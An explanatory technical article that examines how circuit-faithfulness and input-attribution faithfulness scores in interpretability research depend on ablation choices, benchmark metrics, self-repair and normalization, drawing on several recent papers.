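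### What happened to the 87%

When Miller and colleagues retested the indirect-object circuit with other choices, the score moved in both directions.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Replace activations with values from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
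| Compute the average activation over more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The result for connections is the most troubling. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, so the test that best matches their claim ablates all other connections and positions. Under that test the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues point out that such a score would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different connections.

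The score also depends on the mix of prompts. It was higher for sentences that name the giver first ("When John and Mary...") than for those that name the receiver first. Scores varied far more between individual prompts, with the middle half spanning as much as 50 percentage points. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model barely prefers either name. An average of 87% can therefore come from a circuit that scores below 100% on some prompts and above 100% on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

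Two other circuits were similarly sensitive. One recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, in Pythia 2.8B. Replacing every activation in the model with an average reduced accuracy to about 33%, the rate for random guessing. Replacing them with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport reduced it to 0%, because those values point to a wrong answer. A circuit with 30% accuracy would be no better than guessing in the first test but well above the floor in the second. (The researchers who proposed this circuit wanted only to locate where the model retrieves the fact, so a low score doesn't refute them.)

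The other circuit completes documentation for Python functions in a four-layer model. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections, it scored much higher if they replaced values with averages than if they used values from another prompt. It scored poorly when they preserved only the token positions in its published description, which suggests that the model does part of the computation at other positions.

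There is no standard correction for these differences. Ablating connections instead of components raised the score of the indirect-object circuit, but a similar change lowered the score in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). They studied a copying task in which a model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and must produce the next word. They used ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections whose ablation barely changes the output, to find circuits for this task in five Pythia models under five conditions. They then tested the connections shared by the circuits from all five conditions.

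Keeping only the selected connections gave an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62, depending on the model. Also keeping every other outgoing connection from the same components gave 0.51 to 0.99. The difference was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. A study that preserved whole components could therefore report a nearly perfect circuit where one that preserved only the selected connections would report a poor one.

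### The ablation is part of the task

Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no correct ablation for measuring a circuit's faithfulness, and they use compiled models to show why. A compiled model is a small transformer whose weights come directly from a short program instead of from training, so researchers know exactly what each connection does.

One of these models reports, at each position in a text, what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. This calculation requires each token's position, and one connection from the input to an attention head supplies only this information. Because positions are the same in every prompt, replacing the activation on that connection with its value from another prompt changes nothing, so the connection doesn't seem to belong to the circuit. But replacing the activation with zeros removes the position information and makes the model fail,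 so the connection does belong.

This ambiguity affected an earlier comparison of discovery methods. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues tested three algorithms on compiled models, and none fully recovered the known circuit. But the algorithms used replacement values from other prompts, or approximations of them, while the known circuit was what the model required under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to score connections directly, then compared all three with the circuit required under the algorithms' own ablation. All three recovered it perfectly.

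The same issue arises in indirect object identification, where GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the correct name, such as John or Mary. To score well under zero ablation, a circuit has to include whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name. If ablated activations are instead replaced with their average over similar sentences, the circuit only has to choose between the names. Scores from these two ablations measure success at different tasks, even if both papers use the same name for the task.

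### A benchmark for discovery methods

Mueller and colleagues tried to remove this freedom in their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The benchmark pairs each prompt with a fixed set of counterfactual prompts, which supply the replacement values. It also fixes the metric (the logit difference) and the zero point (the empty circuit).

Mueller and colleagues also wanted to stop the choice of circuit size from affecting comparisons, since larger circuits usually find it easier to match the model. A discovery method therefore has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the connections, the benchmark's two scores are

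CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve. It rewards methods for finding components that help the model give the right answer, even if the resulting circuit outperforms the model. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, so it penalizes circuits that do better than the model as well as those that do worse. Mueller and colleagues introduced two scores because earlier papers had used "faithfulness" both for finding helpful components and for matching the model's performance, sometimes within the same study.

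CPR and CMD were designed to compare discovery methods, not individual circuits. Both are calculated from circuits of several sizes, so a single circuit, such as Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads, has neither score. The scores also have no known best or worst value for a real model. CMD would be 0 if circuits of every size matched the model exactly, including one with only 0.1% of the connections, but nobody knows how close to 0 a perfect discovery method could come.

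This makes comparisons between tasks hard to interpret. EAP-IG-inputs, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each connection, had the best average results. In Llama 3.1 8B, it had a CMD of 0.01 on indirect objects and 0.22 on a set of difficult science questions. It may have missed important connections for the science questions, or those questions may need so much of the network that no small circuit could answer them.

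A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model would have a CMD of 0.75. The largest partial circuit has 50% of the connections, so the distance from perfect faithfulness is 1 up to that point and then falls in a straight line to 0, which gives 0.5 + 0.25. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75, which means they recovered almost nothing. Scores can be worse than 0.75, because a circuit can favor the wrong answer or overshoot the full model. One published method scored 0.83 on indirect objects in Llama 3.1.

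A good CMD also doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right connections. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to use a known circuit and checked how well each method ranked that circuit's connections above the others. Measuring the exact effect of patching each connection, instead of estimating it, gave the best CMD on indirect objects in GPT-2 small (0.02). But on the model with the known circuit, it scored 0.28 out of a perfect 1, worse than a random ranking (0.44). Mueller and colleagues suggest that the score may have been low because the method was so slow that they had to use fewer examples.

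The fixed ablation also favors some discovery methods. Circuits found with counterfactual ablations did better than those found with mean ablations. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark uses counterfactual ablations for evaluation too. The ranking might differ under another ablation.

### The 2025 shared task

In a 2025 community competition that used the benchmark, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One team averaged the scores from several existing methods. Another discarded connections whose effect changed sign from one sample of prompts to the next. The third measured the effects of complete paths through the network instead of single connections.

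Several entries matched or beat the strongest earlier methods, but the improvements were often small, such as a CMD of 0.02 instead of 0.03 on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Methods that did well in one model didn't always do well in another. On the same task, the path-based method scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. Most entries also covered only some combinations of model and task, so averaging each team's results would compare teams on different problems.

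On the indirect-object task in Gemma 2, EAP-IG-inputs had a CPR of 3.20, so on average its circuits recovered more than three times the gap between the empty circuit and the full model. The same method had a CMD of 0.04 on that task, which would indicate an almost perfect match to the model. The two scores must describe different circuits, because CMD is always at least as large as the difference between CPR and 1, which here is 2.20. The likely reason is that a method can select connections either by how much they help the right answer, which raises CPR, or by the size of their effect in either direction, which lowers CMD. A method's two scores therefore don't show that one set of circuits both performs strongly and matches the model.

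### Which circuit sizes should count most?

Both benchmark scores give equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size. Circuits with up to 2% of the connections therefore determine only about 2% of the score, although researchers most want to find small circuits. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) proposes a circuit recognition score (CRS) that averages over the logarithm of circuit size, so the range from 1% to 2% counts as much as the range from 10% to 20%. CRS also gives no credit for overshooting the full model.

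In a comparison of two faithfulness curves for a grammar task in Qwen3-1.7B, one curve shows that very small circuits recover the behaviour. The other shows no recovery below about 1% of the components, then overshoots full recovery.

| | Early recovery | Late recovery, then overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| CPR (higher is better) | 0.94 | **1.01** |
| CMD (lower is better) | 0.06 | **0.05** |
| CRS (higher is better) | **0.76** | 0.59 |

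The late curve does better on both of the benchmark's scores, while the early curve does better on CRS. Neither ranking is wrong, but the early curve is more relevant to someone who wants a small circuit to study.

The choice of score can even change which method looks better. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their own discovery method, JuntaLearner, with Matryoshka Attribution on twelve combinations of model and task from the benchmark. Matryoshka Attribution had better CPR and CRS for faithfulness, but its CMD was worse, averaging about 0.92 compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner. Its circuits overshot the full model's performance by so much that, by CMD, it did worse than a method whose circuits recover nothing.

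Results for small circuits can also differ sharply from a benchmark average. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested EAP-IG on their copying task with circuits the same size as ACDC's, which kept about 3% to 12% of the connections in the four larger models. The EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the models' accuracy, while ACDC's recovered at least 79%. This is compatible with EAP-IG's strong benchmark results, which came from different tasks, models and metrics, but it shows that the best method on the benchmark isn't necessarily the best one for finding a small circuit on a new task.

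### Self-repair and the effect of removing a circuit

Faithfulness measures what a circuit can do when everything else in the model is ablated. A different test ablates only the circuit. The two tests can disagree because of self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one. Thomas McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect in 2023.

Suppose a group of primary heads produces a logit difference of 3. A group of backup heads contributes nothing while the primary heads are working, but produces a difference of 2.5 when they aren't. With both groups ablated, the difference is 0.

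| Circuit | Faithfulness (ablate everything else) | Removal effect (ablate only the circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary heads | 100% | 17% |
| Backup heads | 83% | 0% |
| Both groups | 100% | 100% |

The primary heads can do the whole task alone, but the model performs almost as well without them. The backup heads also score well when run alone, even though the model doesn't normally use them. A circuit has to include both groups to score well on both tests, running the circuit alone and removing it from the model.

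Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the removal effect "kill" and define it as

kill = (full model − circuit ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Kill is one minus the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report the same kind of test on the opposite scale. Their "completeness" is the share of the behaviour that remains after they ablate the circuit, so the best score is 0. The primary heads in the example would score 17% on kill and 83% on completeness.

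Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that were nearly perfect on both tests for a task that requires a verb to agree with its subject. But the sentences followed four simple templates. The zero point was also the model with all units of the chosen type ablated, so it differs between circuits of neurons and circuits of attention outputs.

Self-repair can reverse the ranking of components. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the name movers in GPT-2 small, the primary heads had an effect of 0.14 on the logit difference and their backups 0.74. The primary heads looked less important because the backups compensated for their loss, while nothing compensated for the loss of the backups. The researchers then repeated the measurement over many sets of heads, holding later components at their normal values so that they couldn't compensate. This time the primary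 heads had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60.

This correction holds the backup heads fixed to measure how much the primary heads normally contribute, so it doesn't show what would happen if the primary heads failed and the backups could respond. It also isn't a reliable way to find better circuits. When JuntaLearner held all later heads fixed during its search, its circuits for GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B got worse on every measure.

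Discovery methods tend to do best on the test that resembles their own search procedure. Matryoshka Attribution searches by ablating everything outside a candidate circuit, as a faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner ablates the circuit itself. In a comparison over fifteen combinations of model and task, Matryoshka Attribution had better faithfulness than JuntaLearner's default version in eight, but ablating the circuit had a stronger effect for JuntaLearner in twelve. A paper that reported only one of these tests could therefore make either method look better, depending on which test it chose.

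### Is the circuit specific to the task?

If removing a circuit has a large effect, the circuit could be carrying out the task, or it could contain components the model needs for every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities using five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification and science questions.

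They found circuits with two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks with the highest scores. A task's circuit was the set of components selected in at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit's components to zero and measured the fall in accuracy on new examples.

Ablating that much of a network could do damage whichever components were involved. As a control, Li and Subramani ablated random components from outside the circuit, matching the circuit's size and its mix of attention heads and MLP blocks. Ablating the circuit did clearly more damage than the control on every task except Boolean logic, so most of the circuits passed by the usual standard.

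They then ablated each task's circuit and tested the model on the other tasks. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With RelP, the gap was 5.4 points. The size-matched control couldn't have revealed this, because it drew only from components outside the circuit. A component that is important for every task will usually be in the circuit and therefore missing from the control.

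The control may have another weakness in the Gemma 2 models, where MLP blocks made up more than 93% of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit that uses most of them leaves few for a matched control.

Circuits with different functions could also produce a gap near zero if ablating any one of them reduced accuracy to zero. But two other results suggest that sharing was a large part of the explanation. First, the circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. Second, Li and Subramani separately ablated the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. Except for addition, this reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the components' own task, or more. Ablating the addition components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

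Circuits of individual neurons were much more task-specific. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's; with RelP, the difference was 26.8 points. The indirect-object task was an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy on that task unchanged. The selected neurons also varied widely between examples. A task's circuit covered a median of about 4% of the neurons selected on an individual example, compared with 89% (EAP-IG) or 78% (RelP) for circuits of heads and MLP blocks.

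These results make it harder to compare circuits of different types. A circuit of heads and MLP blocks can describe what a model does consistently across examples but reveal little about what distinguishes the task, while a circuit of neurons can separate tasks but leave out most of what the model does on any one example. Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons worked well across examples, but those examples were variations on four templates.

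The discovery method can also affect a circuit more than the task does. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. For heads and MLP blocks, overlap was 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks, but only 0.23 between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task. If two papers use different methods and find different circuits for two tasks, the difference may be due to the methods rather than the tasks.

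Vaidyanathan and colleagues turned specificity into a score, which they call "net":

net = min(1, kill on the task) − average of max(0, kill) on other tasks

If ablating a circuit removes 90% of the behaviour on its own task and an average of 70% on other tasks, its net score is 0.2. The limits prevent the score from rising further when ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating every candidate component. They also prevent improvement on one task from offsetting harm to another.

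The net score can reveal failures that the kill score does not. In Qwen3-1.7B, one version of EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three of the five, meaning that its circuits for those tasks did more damage to the other tasks, on average, than to the one they were supposed to explain.

Net scores depend on which comparison tasks researchers include. A circuit for addition will seem more specific if the comparison tasks are about grammar than if they are other kinds of arithmetic. Vaidyanathan and colleagues left entity tracking out of the comparison tasks for GPT-2 small because the model can barely do it, so the net scores for GPT-2 small and Qwen3 are averages over different sets of tasks.

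### Hypothesis tests

Another approach is to replace scores with formal tests that a circuit passes or fails. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces three strict tests of whether a circuit does what an ideal circuit should.

- **Equivalence:** on a randomly chosen prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
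- **Independence:** after the circuit is ablated, how well the remaining network does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant one, which the researchers simulate by adding random paths to the circuit.

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. The two in compiled models passed all three tests. A circuit that continues repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and the circuit for Python documentation passed the minimality test. The circuits for indirect objects and for the greater-than task, both in GPT-2 small, failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

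Pass/fail results are easier to compare than percentages, but they don't show how far a circuit is from the full model. A circuit whose logit difference was 0.01 below the full model's on every prompt would never outperform the model, so it would fail the equivalence test, even though so small a gap would hardly matter.

The number of prompts also affects the result. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the researchers find no significant evidence against it, so passing is easier with fewer prompts. A circuit that passes with 50 prompts therefore isn't necessarily better than one that fails with 5,000. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their tests miss a real departure from the ideal.

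### What does beating random circuits show?

Shi and colleagues also used a more flexible test, in which they checked whether a circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. They built the random circuits from complete paths between the model's input and output, and made them progressively larger. The circuits for indirect objects and the greater-than task were significantly more faithful than even random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. The other two circuits from trained models were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the connections.

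The first two circuits aren't necessarily better. The other two come from much smaller models, where a large random circuit is more likely to contain the entire candidate by chance. Comparing a candidate with random circuits that have a fixed percentage of the model's connections is therefore a harder test in some models than in others.

Comparisons with random circuits can mislead when researchers ablate the circuit instead of the rest of the model. On the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, Shi and colleagues found that ablating the published circuit changed the output more than ablating the entire model when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts. This did not happen with zero ablation. They conclude that the effect of removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

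In Bayat Makou and colleagues' study of copying, each of the 75 circuits that ACDC found beat 100 random circuits with the same number of connections. A circuit no different from a random one would have only a 1 in 101 chance of doing this. Luck can't explain 75 such results, so ACDC had clearly found connections that matter for copying.

But these random circuits are easy to beat, because they were made of individual connections that didn't have to join up. Suppose copying requires three specific connections. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, ACDC's circuits kept 2.8% of the connections, and a random circuit of that size would include all three about once in 45,000 attempts. In the smallest model, ACDC kept 30.9%, and a random circuit would include all three about once in 34 attempts. The same perfect record against random circuits is therefore much easier to achieve in the larger model.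 Random circuits made of complete paths, as in Shi and colleagues' test, would be harder to beat.

We also can't rank the circuits by whether they beat every random circuit. Two of the 75 recovered only 73% and 76% of Pythia-70m's accuracy and many circuits in larger models recovered more than 90%, yet each of them beat all 100 random circuits.

A circuit can be faithful, necessary and far better than chance, yet share only a minority of its connections with other circuits that perform the same task. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times for each model and condition, with new sequences each time. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits. Yet circuits from different runs worked almost equally well on each other's test sequences, and ablating any one of the 75 circuits reduced copying accuracy to nearly zero.

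## Can input-attribution faithfulness scores rank different models?

Faithfulness scores for input attributions aren't enough to rank models, because the best attainable score differs from one model to the next. Rescaling the scores to each model's attainable range removes that difference, but the rescaled scores still depend on how inputs interact and how damaged text affects the model's output.

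An input attribution explains an output by giving each input token an importance score. If a classifier rates a film review as positive and an attribution ranks "gorgeous" above "the", removing "gorgeous" should lower the probability of "positive" more than removing "the" does. Attribution faithfulness measures how well the ranking predicts these effects. It does not measure whether a model's written reasoning is faithful.

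### From a ranking to a score

The two standard tests come from a 2020 benchmark by Jay DeYoung and colleagues. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's output when a researcher removes the top-ranked tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when the researcher keeps only the top-ranked tokens, so lower is better. Both depend on how many tokens count as top-ranked, so most papers average over several cut-offs.

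This average is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For an input x with N tokens, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, define it as

AOPC = (1/N) × sum over i = 1 to N of [f(x) − f(x without the first i tokens in the order)]

where f is the model's output. Removing tokens from most to least important gives comprehensiveness, and removing them from least to most important gives sufficiency.

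Other papers average over fewer steps. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use five cut-offs between 1% and 50% of the tokens, so their scores exclude removals of more than half the tokens. Two papers can therefore report different comprehensiveness scores for the same token ranking in the same model.

### Perfect explanations with different scores

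Edin and colleagues use two linear models to show the problem. Each model multiplies four inputs, all set to 1, by fixed weights and adds the results, and both output 1.0. In a linear model, an input's true importance is its weight times its value, so the correct ranking of the inputs is known exactly.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 |
| Total fall after each removal, most important first | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 |
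| **Comprehensiveness (higher is better)** | **0.75** | **0.90** |
| Total fall after each removal, least important first | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 |
| **Sufficiency (lower is better)** | **0.50** | **0.35** |

Both rankings are perfect, but Model 2 scores better on both tests because it relies mostly on one input. Relying on few inputs may be a good property, and Edin and colleagues suggest measuring it separately.

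Interactions between inputs also affect the scores. Edin and colleagues' other two models each use two pairs of inputs, one worth 0.7 and the other 0.3. A pair counts in the OR model if either of its inputs is present, and in the AND model only if both are.

Removing one input from the OR model doesn't change the output, because the other input in its pair is still there. The best order for comprehensiveness removes both inputs of the 0.7 pair first, and the total fall in output after each removal is 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, an average of 0.6. In the AND model, removing one input disables its pair, so the best order gives total falls of 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.925. The lowest possible averages are 0.325 for the OR model and 0.65 for the AND model.

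Even the worst ranking for the AND model has higher comprehensiveness than the best ranking for the OR model, while every ranking for the OR model has better sufficiency than every ranking for the AND model. We would therefore learn nothing about the explanations by comparing the two models' raw scores.

### Attainable limits in real classifiers

Edin and colleagues then tested twelve public text classifiers built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, all with fewer than 130 million parameters. They used five datasets: three for sentiment (Yelp, IMDB and SST2), one for news topics (AG-News) and one for whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). They produced the rankings with eight attribution methods, some of which use attention weights or gradients, while others hide parts of the input and measure how the output changes.

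Searching for the true limits of AOPC was feasible on Yelp reviews of up to 12 words. On these reviews, the highest attainable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A comprehensiveness score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

Their remedy is to rescale each score to the range that the model allows on that input:

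normalized AOPC = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The formula above is the one used in the paper's algorithm. The equation printed in the paper subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would make every score zero or negative. With the formula above, the correct rankings in both linear models get the best possible scores, 1 on comprehensiveness and 0 on sufficiency.

An older normalization doesn't achieve this. Zhao and Aletras divide the score by the fall in output when the whole input is blank, a correction Samuel Carton and colleagues proposed in 2020 for fairer comparison across models and tasks. The output of both linear models falls from 1 to 0 on a blank input, so dividing by that fall leaves their scores at 0.75 and 0.90.

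### What the search for the limits costs

The exact version of the method scores every possible order of removal. Twelve tokens have about 479 million orders, and Edin and colleagues count one pass through the model for each. An exact search could use fewer passes, because the score depends only on the model's output for each set of removed tokens, and twelve tokens have only 4,096 such sets. But the number of sets doubles with every extra token, so even this search is infeasible for a paragraph.

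For longer texts they use beam search, which builds the removal order one token at a time. At each step it tries every remaining token as the next removal and keeps only the B partial orders with the most extreme scores. The search runs once for the upper limit and once for the lower. For a text of N tokens, the number of model passes grows with B × N², compared with N for an ordinary AOPC score. With B = 5, a 100-token text took BERT about a minute on one A100 graphics processor, and a 512-token text took about ten.

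A beam of 5 was enough for every dataset except AG-News, which needed 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that the AG-News models respond only when several words are removed together. The OR model shows why this would matter. With a beam of 1, all four first removals look equally useless, and if the search keeps an input from the 0.3 pair, it finds an upper limit of 0.4 instead of 0.6. The best ranking then gets a normalized score of 3.67. A beam that is too small can only make the range too narrow, so scores outside 0 to 1 are a sign that the search has failed.

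### Models change places more than methods do

Edin and colleagues compared the rankings before and after normalizing on the longer texts. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and falls as more pairs change places.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
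| SST2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | **0.25** | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalizing changed the ranking of the models more than the ranking of the attribution methods in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception is sufficiency on SNLI, where the models kept their order and some methods changed places. On SST2, the two correlations for comprehensiveness are practically equal.

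The weakest correlation, 0.25, means that about 37% of model pairs switched order, compared with 5% of method pairs on the same test. It is also the least reliable figure in the table, because only three of the twelve models were trained on AG-News and each attribution method therefore contributes only three pairs of models.

The ranking of methods is stable because, on a single input in a single model, normalizing subtracts the same constant from every method's score and divides by another, which can't change their order. The order can change only when scores are averaged over many inputs, because inputs with a narrow range gain weight. Edin and colleagues therefore see no need to normalize when the aim is only to rank methods within one model, though they caution that they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

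Edin and colleagues list eleven studies from leading machine-learning venues that compared AOPC scores across models, and argue that their conclusions may need to be re-evaluated. Several of these studies proposed architectures or training methods meant to make models easier to explain. Such a method might make attributions more faithful, or it might only make the model rely on fewer words. Edin and colleagues didn't recompute the studies' results, so they give reason to doubt the evidence but don't show that any particular conclusion is false.

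### Equal limits, unequal chance levels

Normalized scores have the same endpoints in every model, but the average score of a random ranking still differs between models. The averages below are over all 24 possible orders in the four small models.

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Average over all orders | Highest AOPC | Average after normalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear 1 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 | **0.50** |
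| Linear 2 | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 | **0.50** |
| OR | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 | **0.33** |
| AND | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 | **0.67** |

A normalized comprehensiveness of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance in the linear models, better than chance in the OR model and worse than chance in the AND model.

This matters for the differences that remain after normalizing. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method (DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through the network) had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa fits the methods' assumptions less well, for example the assumption that inputs act independently. A lower chance level in RoBERTa could also explain part of the gap, and we can't separate these explanations using the two limits alone.

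A narrow AOPC range causes the same problem as a small denominator in a recovery fraction. In a linear model with weights of 0.24, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.26, AOPC can only vary between 0.6175 and 0.6325. Ranking the inputs in reverse order would score 0 on normalized comprehensiveness, even though the mistake is trivial because the inputs matter almost equally.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also disagree about which explanation is better, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. For example, suppose one explanation of the OR model names both inputs of the 0.7 pair, and another names one input from each pair. Removing the 0.7 pair lowers the output by 0.7, while removing one input from each pair doesn't change it, so the first explanation scores better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the 0.7 pair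 lowers the output by 0.3, while keeping only one input from each pair doesn't change it, so the second explanation scores better on sufficiency.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test must be justified by the purpose of the explanation, such as telling a loan applicant the main reasons for a refusal. In the linear models, a single ranking is the best possible on both tests. No ranking is the best possible on both in the OR model, so normalizing can't make it fair to compare the two kinds of model on both tests at once.

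### Damaged text

A more basic objection is that removing words produces text unlike anything the model saw in training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021), one of the eleven studies, gives an extreme case. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words by sentiment, then tests an attribution by replacing the word with a mask token. The model never saw a mask during that training, so its output for the mask, and therefore the faithfulness score, depends largely on its random starting weights and its designer's choices.

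Normalizing by attainable limits doesn't solve this, because the limits come from the model's outputs on the same damaged texts. It may make things worse, since a search for the most extreme scores will pick up any odd output that produces one. Suppose linear model 1 is unchanged except that masking the least important input by itself lowers the output by 0.9 instead of 0.1. The upper limit rises from 0.75 to 0.80 and the lower limit from 0.50 to 0.525. The ranking by weight still has a comprehensiveness of 0.75, but its normalized score falls from 1 to 0.82. Two models that give identical outputs on every intact text could therefore get different scores because one of them produces unusual outputs when an input is masked.

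Edin and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-2, which has no mask token. They replaced words with the end-of-text token instead, and the model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores on SNLI were similar. They suspect that these tokens changed the output regardless of which words they replaced. BERT and RoBERTa learned to handle masks in pretraining, so comparing their scores with GPT-2's also compares two ways of removing a word.

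One solution is to train the model on damaged text. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training example with between 5% and 50% of its tokens kept, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes such training part of the definition of faithfulness. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025) fine-tune an existing model for the same purpose. But training produces a different model, which is a problem for anyone auditing a deployed system. Retraining can also change how many words a model relies on, and therefore the limits of the scores it can attain.

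Another solution is to damage the text less. Zhao and Aletras randomly zero some of the numbers in each token's vector, in proportion to the token's importance score, instead of removing whole tokens. Their version of comprehensiveness scored a real attribution above a random one 53% of the time, a modest improvement on the ordinary version's 39% (ties count as failures).

### Larger language models

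Edin and colleagues tested models that are small by current standards. They expect their method's running time to grow in proportion to model size. If it does, a 100-token text that took a minute with BERT would take more than an hour with an 8-billion-parameter model.

Attainable limits probably vary in larger models too. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found that the attention mechanism of current language models has an interaction like the one in the OR model. When two positions carry similar information, suppressing the attention score of one shifts weight to the other, and the output barely changes. They used comprehensiveness and sufficiency to compare attribution methods on seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

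Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and found a flaw in the softer kind of removal, which leaves more of the text intact when an attribution's scores are high overall. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and got 0.132 on this version of sufficiency (higher is better), beating six of the seven real attribution methods. Integrated Gradients, a standard method, kept 18 tokens and scored 0.089. Huang and Chan correct for this by rescaling every attribution to keep the same expected share of the text.

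Huang and Chan divide each effect by the effect of a blank input, but the corrected scores still can't be used to rank models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness scores ranged from 1.56 to 2.40 in one of their two main models and from 0.40 to 0.50 in the other. Random attributions in the first model scored 1.89, almost four times as high as the best method in the second. Huang and Chan use the scores to compare methods within each model, so this gap doesn't affect their comparisons. They also acknowledge that their altered inputs may still differ from natural text.

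In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested whether it matters how words are removed, using seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens that an attribution ranked highest and either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They then measured how much of the prediction was preserved. The score is a win rate, the share of 50 random token sets of the same size that preserved less.

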